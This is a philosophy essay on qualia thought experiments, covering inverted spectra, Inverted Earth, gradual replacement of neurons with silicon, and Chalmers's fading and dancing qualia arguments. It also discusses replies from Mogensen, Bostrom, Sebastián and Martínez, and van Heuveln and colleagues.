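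Daniel Dennett doubts that we can rely on her memory. In 1988 he described two professional coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy their company's coffee. Chase says that it tastes the same but that his standards have changed. Sanborn says that his standards are the same but that the coffee tastes different to him. Dennett argues that neither man can tell by introspection whether he is right. If the taste had slowly changed for Chase, and his memory of the old taste had changed with it, he would still say that it tasted the same.

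Dennett applies this to surgery too. The surgeons could swap the woman's colour signals soon after they leave the eye, or leave the signals alone and alter the connections that let her compare what she sees with what she remembers. Either way, she would wake up and say that strawberries had turned green. She could not tell which operation she had undergone, though the second might have changed only her memories of colour and her reactions to it.

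This is a strong objection to taking the woman's word as final, but her word need not be the only evidence. If the surgeons know that they exchanged signals from the retina and did not touch her memory, the best explanation of what she says the next morning is that strawberries look different to her. By the third stage, however, her speech, beliefs and reactions have adapted, and her experience may have adapted with them, leaving her with a false memory of how strawberries used to look. By the fourth stage she no longer has the memory. Shoemaker's argument is therefore more convincing about the day after surgery than about the end of her life.

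Ross varies the case to show the risk of relying on her testimony alone. Suppose that a scan at the third stage shows that her brain has fully reversed the surgery's effects, yet she insists that strawberries still look as limes used to. If we believed her, we would have to accept that two physically identical brains can have different colour experiences. Block and Shoemaker think that colour qualia are physical properties of the brain, so they must reject this and allow that she could be mistaken.

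If her colours are still inverted at the end, the case is a problem for functionalists who define seeing red by its typical causes and effects. Organisational invariance is less threatened, because her brain now contains both the surgeons' changes and whatever changes let her use colour words normally again, so it is unlikely to match her earlier brain neuron by neuron.

### Inverted Earth

Block designed another case, Inverted Earth, so that nobody has to adapt to inverted experiences. Everything on this planet has the opposite colour to its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow, grass is red and ripe strawberries are green. People there also use colour words the other way round, so they call the yellow sky "blue".

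One night the inhabitants abduct you, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and leave you in a place that matches your home except for its inverted colours. The lenses cancel the inversion, so strawberries look red to you when you wake up. Your neighbours also call them "red", so you notice nothing. At first you are wrong about the strawberries' colour. But Block thinks that after about fifty years there, your words and beliefs will refer to the same colours as your neighbours' do. When you say that strawberries are "red", you will mean that they are green, and you will be right. He compares this to someone who knows Margaret Thatcher by sight and moves to a planet where she has a double. At first the newcomer mistakes the double for Thatcher, but after many years "That's Thatcher" will be about the double and will be true.

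The target is representationalism, the view that the phenomenal character of an experience depends on what the experience represents. According to its strong form, seeing red feels as it does because having that quale is the same thing as visually representing something as red. The table shows Block's description of your experiences once you have adapted. Q<sub>G</sub> is the quale that people on Earth have when they look at green things.

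| What you look at | Its colour | Your quale | What your experience represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strawberry on Earth | Red | Q<sub>R</sub> | Red |
| A strawberry on Inverted Earth | Green | Q<sub>R</sub> | Green |
| A lime on Inverted Earth | Red | Q<sub>G</sub> | Red |

The two strawberries give you the same quale although your experiences represent different colours, so a quale cannot be the same thing as representing a colour. A weaker form of representationalism holds that two experiences can differ in quale only if they also differ in what they represent. The strawberry on Earth and the lime on Inverted Earth are a problem for this view too, because your experiences of them both represent red but have different qualia.

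Inverted Earth is also a problem for what Block calls long-arm functionalism, which includes the coloured things outside a person among the causes that define an experience. It does not threaten organisational invariance if we count the light that has passed through the lenses as the input, because your organisation and your experience are then the same on both planets.

Representationalists can deny that what your experience represents ever changes. On Dretske's theory, a state represents what it evolved to indicate, and fifty years do not change that, so your experience still represents the green strawberry as red. Fiona Macpherson objects that this fits badly with the change in your beliefs. If you say that the strawberry looks "red", and that word now means green for you, you are wrong about how it looks to you, as you will be whenever you describe a colour experience. Kalderon and Hilbert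 have responded to this sort of worry, but Dretske's view seems to require either such systematic mistakes or a theory on which your beliefs do not change either.

Shoemaker allows that the colour an experience represents could change while its quale stays the same. But he holds that experiences also represent what he calls appearance properties, such as a strawberry's disposition to produce Q<sub>R</sub> in certain perceivers. Your experiences of the two strawberries would represent different colours but the same appearance property, and qualia vary only with the appearance property represented. This avoids the counterexample, but Shoemaker has to mention qualia to define appearance properties, so his version cannot explain qualia in terms of something else.

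Externalists can instead deny that your quale stays the same. They could say that strawberries come to look green to you over the decades, as what your experience represents changes. Block points out that your brain could stay the same in all the physical ways that matter, and you would never notice any difference. Ross, who favours externalism, thinks introspection may be a poor guide to what makes an experience feel as it does. He may be right, but then externalists need some other reason to think your experience changed.

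## Replacing neurons one by one

Swapping someone's cone pigments or colour signals changes how the parts of their visual system affect one another, so these cases do not test whether the brain's material also matters. To test that, we would have to change the material and keep the organisation the same. Several philosophers have imagined a surgeon who does this by replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Chalmers argues that if the resulting silicon brain felt nothing, something very implausible would have to happen during the surgery.

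He credits others with the thought experiment. Pylyshyn discussed neural replacement in a 1980 commentary, *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, and Savitt and Cuda took up the idea later in the 1980s. John Searle gave his own version in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

### From Dave to Robot

Chalmers assumes, in order to refute it, that absent qualia are nomologically possible. He imagines being at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans, with a throbbing headache and a good view of the players' red and yellow uniforms. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls the spectator Dave. Robot is a functional isomorph of Dave made of silicon, and by assumption it has no experience. A series of small steps connects the two:

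1. A surgeon replaces one of Dave's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny sensors convert the electrical signals and ions that reach the chip into digital form, and other devices convert its answer back.
2. She replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals, so she removes the converters between them.
3. She carries on with larger and larger groups of neighbours. Chemical signals now matter only at the edges of the silicon region.
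4. She replaces the last neuron. If other brain cells, such as glia, contribute to the organisation, she replaces them too.

At every stage the patient has the same functional organisation as Dave and behaves in the same way. The last system in the series is essentially a copy of Robot.

If silicon could not do a neuron's job, there would be no silicon isomorph, and organisational invariance would not apply to silicon brains. The surgery might also be impossible for a practical reason, such as a lack of room in the skull for the chips. Chalmers thinks such obstacles are irrelevant, because gradual replacement would surely be possible between some pairs of isomorphs, and it would be odd if organisation fixed experience only in those.

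### Sudden loss and gradual fading

Dave is conscious and Robot is not, so experience has to end somewhere in the series, either suddenly or gradually.

If experience vanishes all at once, replacing a single neuron can remove an entire field of vivid experience. Chalmers objects that the laws of nature would then contain a brute discontinuity unlike any we know of. The point at which it happened, whether with 50% of the neurons left or 25%, would also be arbitrary. If the surgeon replaced the decisive neuron gradually, the replacement of a few molecules would end the experience. He adds that she could make experience blink on and off by swapping the neuron and its chip back and forth. Mogensen finds this last point weaker than the others, because some scientists think that ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames with gaps between them. Nobody would notice the gaps, since there is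 no experience during them.

If experience fades instead, there is a patient halfway along whose experience is much poorer than Dave's. Chalmers calls him Joe.

| | Dave | Joe | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of the uniforms | Bright red and yellow | Tepid pink and murky brown | None |
| Experience of the crowd | A loud roar | A distant rumble | None |
| Experience of the headache | Throbbing pain | A very mild twinge | None |
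| What he says about all three | They are vivid | They are vivid | They are vivid |

Joe also claims to see many subtly different shades of red, although most of them look the same to him. If judging is a matter of functional organisation, he sincerely judges that his experience is as rich as Dave's. He is conscious, rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Robot's mistakes bother him less, because in Robot "there is nobody in there to be wrong".

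Experience fades in ordinary life, for example when we fall asleep, but a drowsy person does not function like someone who is wide awake. Dogs have a poorer experience of colour than we do, and they are also worse at telling colours apart, whereas Joe can still tell all the reds apart.

Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience has not faded and that Robot is therefore conscious too. His argument depends mostly on the premise that a rational person could not be so badly wrong about their own experience. Some philosophers reject this premise, and some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that the damage has impaired those patients' reasoning, whereas Joe reasons as well as Dave does.

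People sometimes simplify the argument to an induction, as *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) does: replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so consciousness survives the first replacement and every one after it. This resembles the ancient sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chalmers argues differently. He allows that consciousness could in principle shrink by small steps until none is left, and objects only to what the patients in the middle would be like.

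### Searle's patient

Searle imagines that the patient notices the change. As silicon replaces more of his brain, he finds that he is going blind. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me". His conscious experience shrinks to nothing while his behaviour stays the same.

This patient is not mistaken about his experience, so his case avoids the problem with Joe. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain has no room for his supposed new belief that he is blind, his amazement, or his desire to cry out. His remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done in Dave, where they help to support the thought that this is a nice basketball game. Searle would hardly say that the chips support the new beliefs. The amazement would therefore correspond to nothing in how the brain works,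 and only a very strong kind of dualist could accept that.

Chalmers later held that experiences partly make up our beliefs about them. This view would not be enough to defend Searle's case, because Searle's patient also concludes that he is going blind and is frustrated that he can't tell anyone. Even someone who denies that beliefs are functional states should find it strange that a person could go from enjoying a game to suppressing a scream while the same neurons fire in the same way.

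Searle also considers a case in which the silicon slowly paralyses the patient. Chalmers points out that the chips have then failed to reproduce the brain's organisation, so the case is not a counterexample to organisational invariance.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Even if the argument succeeds, Robot's experiences might differ from Dave's. Suppose Dave sees red where Robot sees blue. Each patient in between could see intermediate colours that are as vivid as Dave's and as different from one another as the patient says they are. Chalmers therefore accepts that the argument does not rule out inverted qualia. Because human colours are unevenly spaced, such a patient might get some colour comparisons wrong, but those mistakes would be small compared with Joe's.

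Chalmers grants that Joe's situation involves no contradiction and argues only that the actual laws of nature are unlikely to allow it, so he does not claim to have proved that Robot is conscious. He compares the thought experiment to Schrödinger's cat, which shows what someone must accept to hold each interpretation of quantum mechanics but does not refute any of them.

Chalmers extends the series to a program running on an ordinary computer. The surgeon replaces the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another. Fewer and fewer people then take on all the tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work, as a single processor might. Chalmers thinks the system would still be conscious, though the person working in it would not have its experiences. Merging the tasks is the step most open to dispute, because critics can deny that it preserves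 the causal organisation. Neurons affect one another directly, whereas marks on paper change only when somebody reads some of them and rewrites others.

According to Phillips (2022), in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Michael Tye holds that a person would stay conscious while chips replaced their neurons one by one, but that a functionally identical body run by a billion people with radios would feel nothing. He infers that a system's history affects whether it has experience. An upload made from a scan has no history of gradual replacement, so someone who agreed with Tye could accept that gradual replacement preserves consciousness and still doubt that the upload is conscious. However, if history can matter, two silicon brains that were alike in every physical detail might differ in experience because a surgeon made one by gradual replacement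 and a factory made the other. Block complains that Tye appeals to "plausibility" at every crucial point, and counts ten variants of the word.

### Replacing only the visual neurons

Mogensen considers a version in which the surgeon, instead of choosing neurons at random, first replaces all the neurons that encode visual information, and no others. If experience requires neural tissue and each part of an experience depends on its own neurons, then after this step the patient still hears the crowd and has a headache, but he has no visual experience, even though he goes on admiring the uniforms.

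This case is very close to an upload that loses one feature of experience and keeps the rest. It is harder to defend than the loss of all experience, because the patient is fully conscious and yet wrong about whether he sees anything. In Robot's case, no conscious being has made a mistake. The patient ends up in the same condition whether his visual experience disappeared suddenly or gradually, so a critic who shows that sudden loss is possible, or who finds a harmless kind of fading, still has to explain this case.

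Chalmers's argument gets weaker as the missing feature gets smaller. He claims that a rational person could not be *massively* mistaken about their experience. It is harder to believe that they could not be mistaken about one shade of red. The hurt of a bad headache is also a single feature, but it would be strange for someone to be wrong about it.

### An experience that neither occurs nor fails to occur

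Mogensen denies that a critic has to choose between sudden loss and fading. He imagines a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing the statue's shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, though there is never a bronze of anyone else.

He suggests that the same could happen to Dave. Suppose that Dave's experience of the game is a particular pattern of brain activity. As the surgeon replaces his neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is *brain* activity. Dave definitely has his vivid experience early in the series, and the patient definitely has no experience by the late stages. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether the patient has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, so nobody in the series has a dim experience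 and calls it vivid.

To explain what "indeterminate" means here, Mogensen first relies on theories of vagueness that allow truth-value gaps, where a sentence is neither true nor false. According to one such theory, supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line, false if it is false wherever we could reasonably draw it, and otherwise neither. For example, suppose the minimum share of neural tissue a system needs to count as a brain could reasonably be set at any whole percentage from 31% to 70%. There are then 40 permissible places to draw the line.

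| Tissue replaced | Lines on which the system is still a brain | "He has Dave's vivid experience" |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 of 40 | True |
| 40% | 30 of 40 | Neither true nor false |
| 50% | 20 of 40 | Neither true nor false |
| 60% | 10 of 40 | Neither true nor false |
| 70% | 0 of 40 | False |

The sentence "The patient has the vivid experience with 50% replaced but not with 51%" is true only if we draw the line at exactly 50%, so on this theory it is not true. The same goes for every other step, so there is no step at which we can truly say the experience vanished. We can also treat the share of permissible lines on which the patient still has the experience as a degree of truth, which falls from 1 to 0 as the surgery goes on. This is a kind of gradual decline, but it does not involve colours turning murky.

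Mogensen himself points out an awkward consequence of the theory. Wherever we draw the line, the experience vanishes at some step. So the sentence "There is a step at which the experience vanishes" is true, even though it is not true of any particular step that the experience vanishes there.

Joe would still say he is definitely conscious, and he would be wrong. Mogensen does not think this should worry us. Chalmers supports his premise with observations of conscious people, and we have no agreed examples of people who were neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

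### Whether consciousness can be vague

For Mogensen's reply to work, there must be borderline cases of consciousness. If Joe has been complaining of a headache, there may be no answer to whether he is in pain. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, Searle, Tye and Colin McGinn, find that unintelligible. They may say that even a very faint pain is a pain, and it seems that either there is something it is like to be Joe or there is not.

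Evolution provides some evidence on the other side. Animals evolved from single-celled ancestors in very small steps, and Mogensen finds it incredible that one of these steps took life from having no experience to having some. The alternatives would be that everything is conscious or that nothing is. The gradual view is also natural for functionalists. Godfrey-Smith (2021) explains in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* that if experience is just what it feels like to be a system that senses, remembers and acts, then it should have emerged gradually, as those abilities did.

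But even if this evidence shows that vague cases exist, it does not show that a half-silicon brain is one of them. An early animal with borderline experience would also have had simpler senses and memory. Joe has all of Dave's abilities, and the only reason to doubt that he is conscious is what his brain is made of.

Mogensen's other argument is more effective against Chalmers. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks that experience *is* a kind of brain activity has reason to expect borderline cases of experience. Chalmers can't simply assume that there are none when he argues against people who hold this view. The argument has less force for someone who thinks that experience is distinct from brain activity and that a law of nature connects the two, because it is hard to see how a basic law could depend on something as vaguely defined as a brain.

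### Fading handwriting

Epistemicists about vagueness reject truth-value gaps. They think that a vague word has a sharp boundary and that we cannot find out where it is. If they are right, replacing one particular neuron turns a brain into something else. A critic who identifies experience with brain activity would then have to accept that experience is lost suddenly.

Mogensen thinks this would be less of a problem than Chalmers suggests. Imagine writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but every legible sentence, including the last, describes socks as bright as those in the first, and after that there is no sentence.

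Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation, here the sentence's claim about Teru's socks, from its vehicle, the pencil mark. Experiences also have contents, and Dave's represents bright red and yellow uniforms. If the surgery degrades only the vehicle, Joe's experience continues to represent the uniforms as bright until the experience ends.

This would also explain why Joe notices nothing. When we try to attend to our experience of a blue sky, we usually attend to the blue of the sky instead. Mogensen assumes only that it is rare or difficult to notice anything else about an experience. If Joe's experience has the same content as Dave's, it is not surprising that he can't tell the difference.

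The analogy shows that something can decline gradually while what it represents stays the same and then disappears. It also makes the point of disappearance seem less mysterious, because any series of fainter sentences has to end somewhere. But I doubt it fully answers Chalmers's worry. A sentence written too faintly is lost because nobody can read it, whereas in the half-silicon brain every other part still responds to the signals as before. Someone who accepts the analogy has to say that the experience is lost anyway, because the medium no longer counts as a brain.

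### Why Mogensen needs holism

A patient whose visual neurons have all been replaced with silicon is a problem for Mogensen. If experience is a pattern of brain activity, it seems that the patient should have lost his visual experience but kept his hearing. He would then be conscious but falsely believe that he has visual experience. Mogensen agrees that this would be a bizarre failure of introspection, so he has to deny that it would happen.

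He does so by adopting what he calls neural holism. On this view, the activity that encodes sound produces an experience of sound only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity that joins sound, sight and the rest into one coherent representation. The larger pattern in the patient's brain is the same as before, including its visual part. If enough of the whole is neural for it to count as brain activity, the patient has Dave's entire experience, including colours. If it is indeterminate whether the whole counts, it is also indeterminate whether the patient has any experience, but he never loses only his sight.

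Mogensen says this does not imply that people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex cannot have the other parts of a normal experience. Their brains still form a coherent overall pattern, but it contains no visual information. In the surgical patient, the visual information is still there and contributes to the whole.

Neural holism follows from a more general view, phenomenal holism, if total experiences are patterns of brain activity. Phenomenal holists think that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. This would explain why the roar of the crowd and the red of the uniforms occur together in a single experience. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, so he cannot easily object to this part of the reply.

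The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity within a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, which suggests, contrary to holism, that experience is built from parts that are conscious on their own. Mogensen points out that people may not be able to report such local activity, so anyone who rejects holism for Lamme's reason also has a reason to doubt Chalmers's premise about introspection. He admits there may be other grounds for rejecting holism. Block, the best-known defender of a biological theory, holds a view much like Lamme's, so he can't use Mogensen's reply and instead rejects the premise about introspection.

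Holism also has odd consequences. Suppose the surgeon replaces only the visual neurons, leaving enough neural tissue for the whole to count as a brain. The patient then experiences colours as vividly as ever, although every neuron that encoded them is gone. If she instead replaces everything *except* the visual neurons, he may have no colour experience, although those neurons are all still in place. A functionalist could fairly ask why silicon is good enough for the visual part of the brain but not for the whole.

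Mogensen defends the possibility that a silicon brain has no experience by denying that replacing the neurons for red, or for pain, could remove only that part of experience. On this view, an upload would lose all of its experience or none of it, so the reply does not support the worry that an upload might lose only a single feature.

### A smooth law with a cliff

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden loss in a different way. They argue that philosophers too readily assume that only an abrupt change at a lower level can cause an abrupt change at a higher one. Their example, which Mogensen describes, is a law for the vividness of experience, *H*:

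d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

The left-hand side is the rate at which vividness changes over time. *L* stands for the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values, and it falls as the surgeon works. Vividness settles where the rate is zero. One such place is *H* = 0, where there is no experience. To find the others, we divide the right-hand side by *H* and set the result to zero:

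*L* + *H*² − *H*⁴ = 0, so *H*² = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*)) / 2

The plus sign gives a stable state, to which vividness returns after a small disturbance. But the square root is real only if 1 + 4*L* is at least zero, so this state disappears when *L* falls below −1/4. At *L* = −1/4, *H*² = 1/2, so *H* is about 0.71.

| *L* | Vividness in the stable non-zero state |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
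| −0.24 | 0.77 |
| −0.25 | 0.71, where the state ends |
| −0.26 | None, so vividness falls towards 0 |

A tiny reduction in *L* can therefore take a patient from a settled vividness of about 0.71 to none. Chalmers anticipated an objection from nonlinear dynamics and answered that one quantity still depends continuously on another in such cases, so there must be intermediate cases. This is wrong about settled states, because no patient settles at a vividness of 0.5 even though the law is smooth.

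Mogensen's main criticism is that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys a law like this. They say only that we should not assume otherwise. He also notes that *H* still passes through every value on its way down, and that the equation does not specify whether the fall takes a millisecond or a week. The *stability* of a given level of vividness changes abruptly, but stability is not a quantity of the kind Chalmers had in mind. We also could not say that a patient is conscious only while his vividness is stable, because any vividness above zero is experience.

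The equation gives two further reasons for doubt. A patient who starts at 1.22 loses more than 40% of his vividness before he reaches the cliff, so he already has a milder version of Joe's problem. The fall is also slow if *L* is only just below −1/4, because vividness stays near 0.71 for a long time. Replacing one neuron would produce a very small overshoot, and the fall takes about ten times as long when the overshoot is a hundred times smaller.

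Between *L* = −1/4 and *L* = 0, the absence of experience is also a stable state. If the surgeon put back the neuron whose replacement had caused the loss, experience would not return until she had restored enough others to bring *L* up to 0. Within this range, two patients with the same number of neurons could differ, one having vivid experience and the other none, because of their histories. This isn't absurd, but it means accepting something like Tye's view that history matters.

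The law does not help with the loss of one feature either. If *H* measured only the vividness of sight, the patient would suddenly lose his visual experience while he could still hear the crowd. He would then be conscious but unaware that he was blind.

### Less experience of the same quality

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests that an experience can diminish in quantity without getting any dimmer. He argues that making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain creates a second painful experience that feels just like the first, which doubles the amount of pain without changing its quality. If there were still only one experience, it would not matter morally whether anyone made the copy.

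Bostrom then argues that the amount of experience need not be a whole number. For simplicity, he assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences. He imagines one whose components each give the correct output with a probability of 0.99. All the outputs in a run of 1,000 operations would be correct only about once in 23,000 attempts. In such a run, the computer goes through the same states as a reliable machine. Bostrom thinks that a computer with completely random components would not be running the program at all, even if every output happened to be correct. There is no obvious point between perfect reliability and pure chance at which experience would switch off. He therefore proposes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as the components become less reliable, and that an error-free run with the 0.99 components might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind.

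It is hard to picture 0.3 units of a pain that feels exactly like one full unit. Bostrom replies that there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has it than when two people do.

If Joe's experience diminished in this way, his reds would be as bright as Dave's and his reports would be accurate; the only difference would be that he had less experience. Bostrom concludes that this undermines Chalmers's argument, though he does not claim that organisational invariance is false.

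Mogensen objects that Bostrom does not say how the series ends. If the quality of the experience never changes, then Robot is conscious. If it stays the same until the last step and then disappears, experience is again lost suddenly. I think Bostrom can answer that the quantity of experience could shrink smoothly towards zero, so that the last replacement removes only a minute amount. That would not require a jump in the laws of nature.

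More seriously, Bostrom's example doesn't explain why silicon would reduce the quantity of experience. In the example the quantity falls because the components become unreliable, but the surgeon's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace. He assumes for simplicity that the right program is enough for experience, and on that assumption we would expect Robot to have a whole mind. A critic of organisational invariance needs some other reason to think that a chip contributes less than a neuron. The critic must also accept that experience has a quantity that nobody could notice in their own case. On this view, an upload with 0.3 units of a headache would want an aspirin just as much as someone with a whole unit, but would have less pain.

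Bostrom's proposal does not cover a patient whose visual neurons are replaced first. If the quantity of his visual experience fell to zero while that of his auditory experience stayed at one, he would be conscious and wrong about whether he had visual experience. Bostrom could say that the quantity falls for his experience as a whole, but then replacing the visual neurons would not remove visual experience alone.

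## Switching between two equivalent circuits

Gradual replacement does not rule out inverted qualia. The colour each patient sees could shift from red to blue between Dave and Robot while staying equally vivid, and none of the patients in between would be badly wrong about their experience. Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996) therefore uses another thought experiment against inversion, the dancing qualia argument, in which a switch in Dave's head determines which of two equivalent circuits he sees with.

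### Dave's backup circuit

The argument goes as follows:

1. Assume, in order to refute it, that Dave and Robot are functional isomorphs but that an apple looks red to Dave and blue to Robot.
2. Between them are patients with 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the brain replaced. Red and blue are so different that at least two neighbours in this series must have noticeably different experiences.
3. For simplicity, let Dave be one of these neighbours and call the other Bill. Bill has silicon chips in a region where Dave has neurons, and the region makes up at most a tenth of the brain. Bill sees blue, or at any rate something noticeably different from Dave's red.
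4. A surgeon puts a copy of Bill's silicon circuit into Dave's head as a backup. It receives the same signals as Dave's own circuit, so the two stay in step, but its outputs go nowhere.
5. The surgeon flips a switch that disconnects the outputs of the neural circuit and connects those of the silicon one.

Before the flip, Dave still sees red, because the backup circuit has no effect on him. After the flip, he is just like Bill except for a disconnected lump of neurons, which the surgeon could destroy without affecting him. His experience of the apple therefore changes from red to blue. If the surgeon flips the switch back and forth, his experience alternates between the two.

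Dave notices none of this. His functional organisation is the same as if the surgeon had left the switch alone, so he doesn't jump, exclaim or lose track of a conversation. If functional organisation determines what he judges, he does not judge that anything has changed. Even if it doesn't, Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that exchanging one circuit for an equivalent one could give Dave a new belief such as "My qualia just flipped". So Dave is rational and looking straight at the apple, but he cannot tell that the colour he experiences keeps changing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that Dave and Robot see different colours.

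The same method applies to absent qualia, since a series that ends in no experience must also contain neighbours whose experiences differ noticeably. Switching between them would make Dave's colours alternate between vivid and dull. The argument doesn't depend on whether experience fades steadily, stops suddenly or changes irregularly along the series.

### How big a change the argument can guarantee

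Let one step be the smallest difference between two experiences that a person could notice if he had them both. Suppose that Dave's experience of the apple is *D* steps from Robot's, and that the surgeon gets from one brain to the other in ten equal stages. The changes in experience at these stages, *j*<sub>1</sub> to *j*<sub>10</sub>, must together cover at least the whole distance:

*j*<sub>1</sub> + *j*<sub>2</sub> + … + *j*<sub>10</sub> ≥ *D*, so the largest change is at least *D*/10.

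If red and blue are 100 steps apart, at least one of the ten stages must change the experience by 10 steps or more, because ten smaller changes would add up to less than 100. A less direct route from red to blue would make the changes larger. But if the two experiences are 9 steps apart, each stage could change the experience by 0.9 of a step, and Dave would notice nothing wherever the surgeon put the switch. A noticeable change is therefore not guaranteed when *D* is less than 10.

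Someone might doubt that a change of 0.9 of a step is a change in experience, since two shades that we can't tell apart may give us the same experience. Chalmers replies that red and blue would then also give us the same experience, because we could go from one to the other through a thousand shades, each indistinguishable from the next.

The argument therefore does not rule out very mild inversions. Robot might see a slightly darker red than Dave, with nine shades in between, each too close to its neighbours for anyone to tell them apart. The surgeon can rule out more of these inversions by switching more of the brain at once.

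| What the surgeon switches at once | Largest change if *D* = 100 | If *D* = 9 | If *D* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the brain | At least 10 steps | At least 0.9 | At least 0.3 |
| A quarter of the brain | At least 25 steps | At least 2.25 | At least 0.75 |
| Everything that the difference depends on | 100 steps | 9 | 3 |

But if the surgeon switched half of the brain, an opponent could say that she had created a new person, who would not notice any change. Chalmers thinks switching 20% or 25% might avoid this objection. Choosing the right region closes the loophole better. If colour experience depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, the surgeon can replace all of that area while leaving most of the brain alone. The switch then produces the whole difference between Dave's colour and Robot's, so the argument covers every inversion large enough to notice.

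This remedy works only if the material of the colour area determines what colour the person sees. On Mogensen's neural holism, replacing that area alone might not change the person's experience, because the brain as a whole would still be mostly neural.

Chalmers also thinks it would be arbitrary for the laws of nature to allow slight inversions but no larger ones. That seems right for colours that could in principle change places. The argument is less convincing against someone like Özkural, who expects a change of material to alter the texture of experience. A material might contribute only a little to what an experience is like, in which case it would not be arbitrary that changing it has only a slight effect.

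### Speed, history and attention

The surgeon cannot use the switch to compare isomorphs that run at very different speeds, because a circuit that ran a thousand times too fast would not work properly with the rest of Dave's brain. She could install a slowed-down copy, but speed itself might still affect qualia. Chalmers thinks it would be odd if speed could invert colours when no other change that preserves organisation could. The limitation still matters for emulations, because even if a program could replace part of a brain, she could use the switch to test only a program that runs at the brain's speed.

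The surgeon can't change Dave's past either. Perhaps people born in the Southern Hemisphere see green where their physical twins born in the North see red. Chalmers points out that birthplace would then have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain. This is a hard claim to accept in order to reject his conclusion, although anyone who agrees with Tye that history matters to consciousness already accepts something like it.

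Inattention is a more realistic loophole, because people often miss large changes in what they are looking at. In *Consciousness is not what it seems*, Frankish (2025) gives the example of a car in a picture of a city street, whose change of colour a viewer will probably not notice if it happens while the screen flickers or their eyes move. Chalmers cites similar experiments from 1995 by Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark. He accepts that inversions could go unnoticed at the edge of the visual field, or wherever else a person isn't attending.

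Someone who relied on this would have to say that a circuit's material affects unattended qualia but not attended ones. If an apple at the edge of Dave's vision looked green because of his silicon circuit, it would presumably turn red when he attended to it. Chalmers reasonably finds such a theory unattractive. The experiments do show that we cannot assume people will notice a change just because it is large, though they do not show that Dave could stare at an apple and miss its turning blue.

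### Whether our own qualia might be changing

Chalmers adds that if qualia depended on the brain's material, they might be dancing in all of us, because the molecules in our neurons change constantly. Evolution has kept the functional properties of neurons fairly stable because animals need them, but there is no such pressure on properties that don't affect function. We dismiss the idea that our colour experiences change from moment to moment because we assume we would notice. Anyone who accepts that Dave could fail to notice has given up this assumption. Chalmers sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should alter an experience when changing the molecules in a neuron does not.

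But a theory that ties qualia to a particular physical property can supply a reason. Suppose that redness depends on a certain type of protein. Cells replace old protein molecules with new ones of the same type, which would make no difference to redness, but switching to a silicon circuit could, because the circuit has no such protein. The property could also stay stable without natural selection, since the body may have only one way of building neurons.

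The problem is more serious for theories that tie experience to a fluctuating property, such as the exact shape of the brain's electric field. Defenders of such a theory have to explain why the fluctuations don't change our experiences, or accept that they do. They could say that the resulting changes are smaller than one step, but they need a reason other than the absence of reported changes. So the worry is a useful test of particular theories, but it doesn't refute every theory on which material matters.

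### Changing experience and noticing the change

To notice that an apple has turned blue, Dave must compare how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago, so the argument depends on what the switch does to his memory. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance!* that Chalmers confuses a change in experience with experiencing a change.

They call the patient CarboBob while his original visual cortex is connected and SiliBob while a silicon copy is connected. The apple looks red to CarboBob and blue to SiliBob. When the surgeon flips the switch, a different experience goes with Bob's body, but it doesn't follow that either CarboBob or SiliBob experiences a change. They do not insist that CarboBob and SiliBob are two people, because someone could identify a person by his material or by his organisation, and they think assuming either would beg the question.

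They then argue that SiliBob would experience no change. On Chalmers's own view, an experience is not a physical state, so the brain cannot store a past experience and retrieve it for comparison. It has to reconstruct the experience, using some of the same mechanisms that were active at the time. If those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, SiliBob uses his silicon cortex to reconstruct how the apple looked earlier. He sees blue now and remembers blue, so as far as he can tell the apple has always looked the same. CarboBob likewise sees red and remembers red.

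To show that this doesn't depend on replacing only one region, van Heuveln and colleagues imagine that each flip instantly destroys Bob's whole brain and creates a copy in the other material. The silicon brain would be the same if there had never been a carbon one, so SiliBob has no more reason to notice a change than if he had always been made of silicon. They argue that in the original case too, his physical state after the flip is the same as if the silicon cortex had been connected all along.

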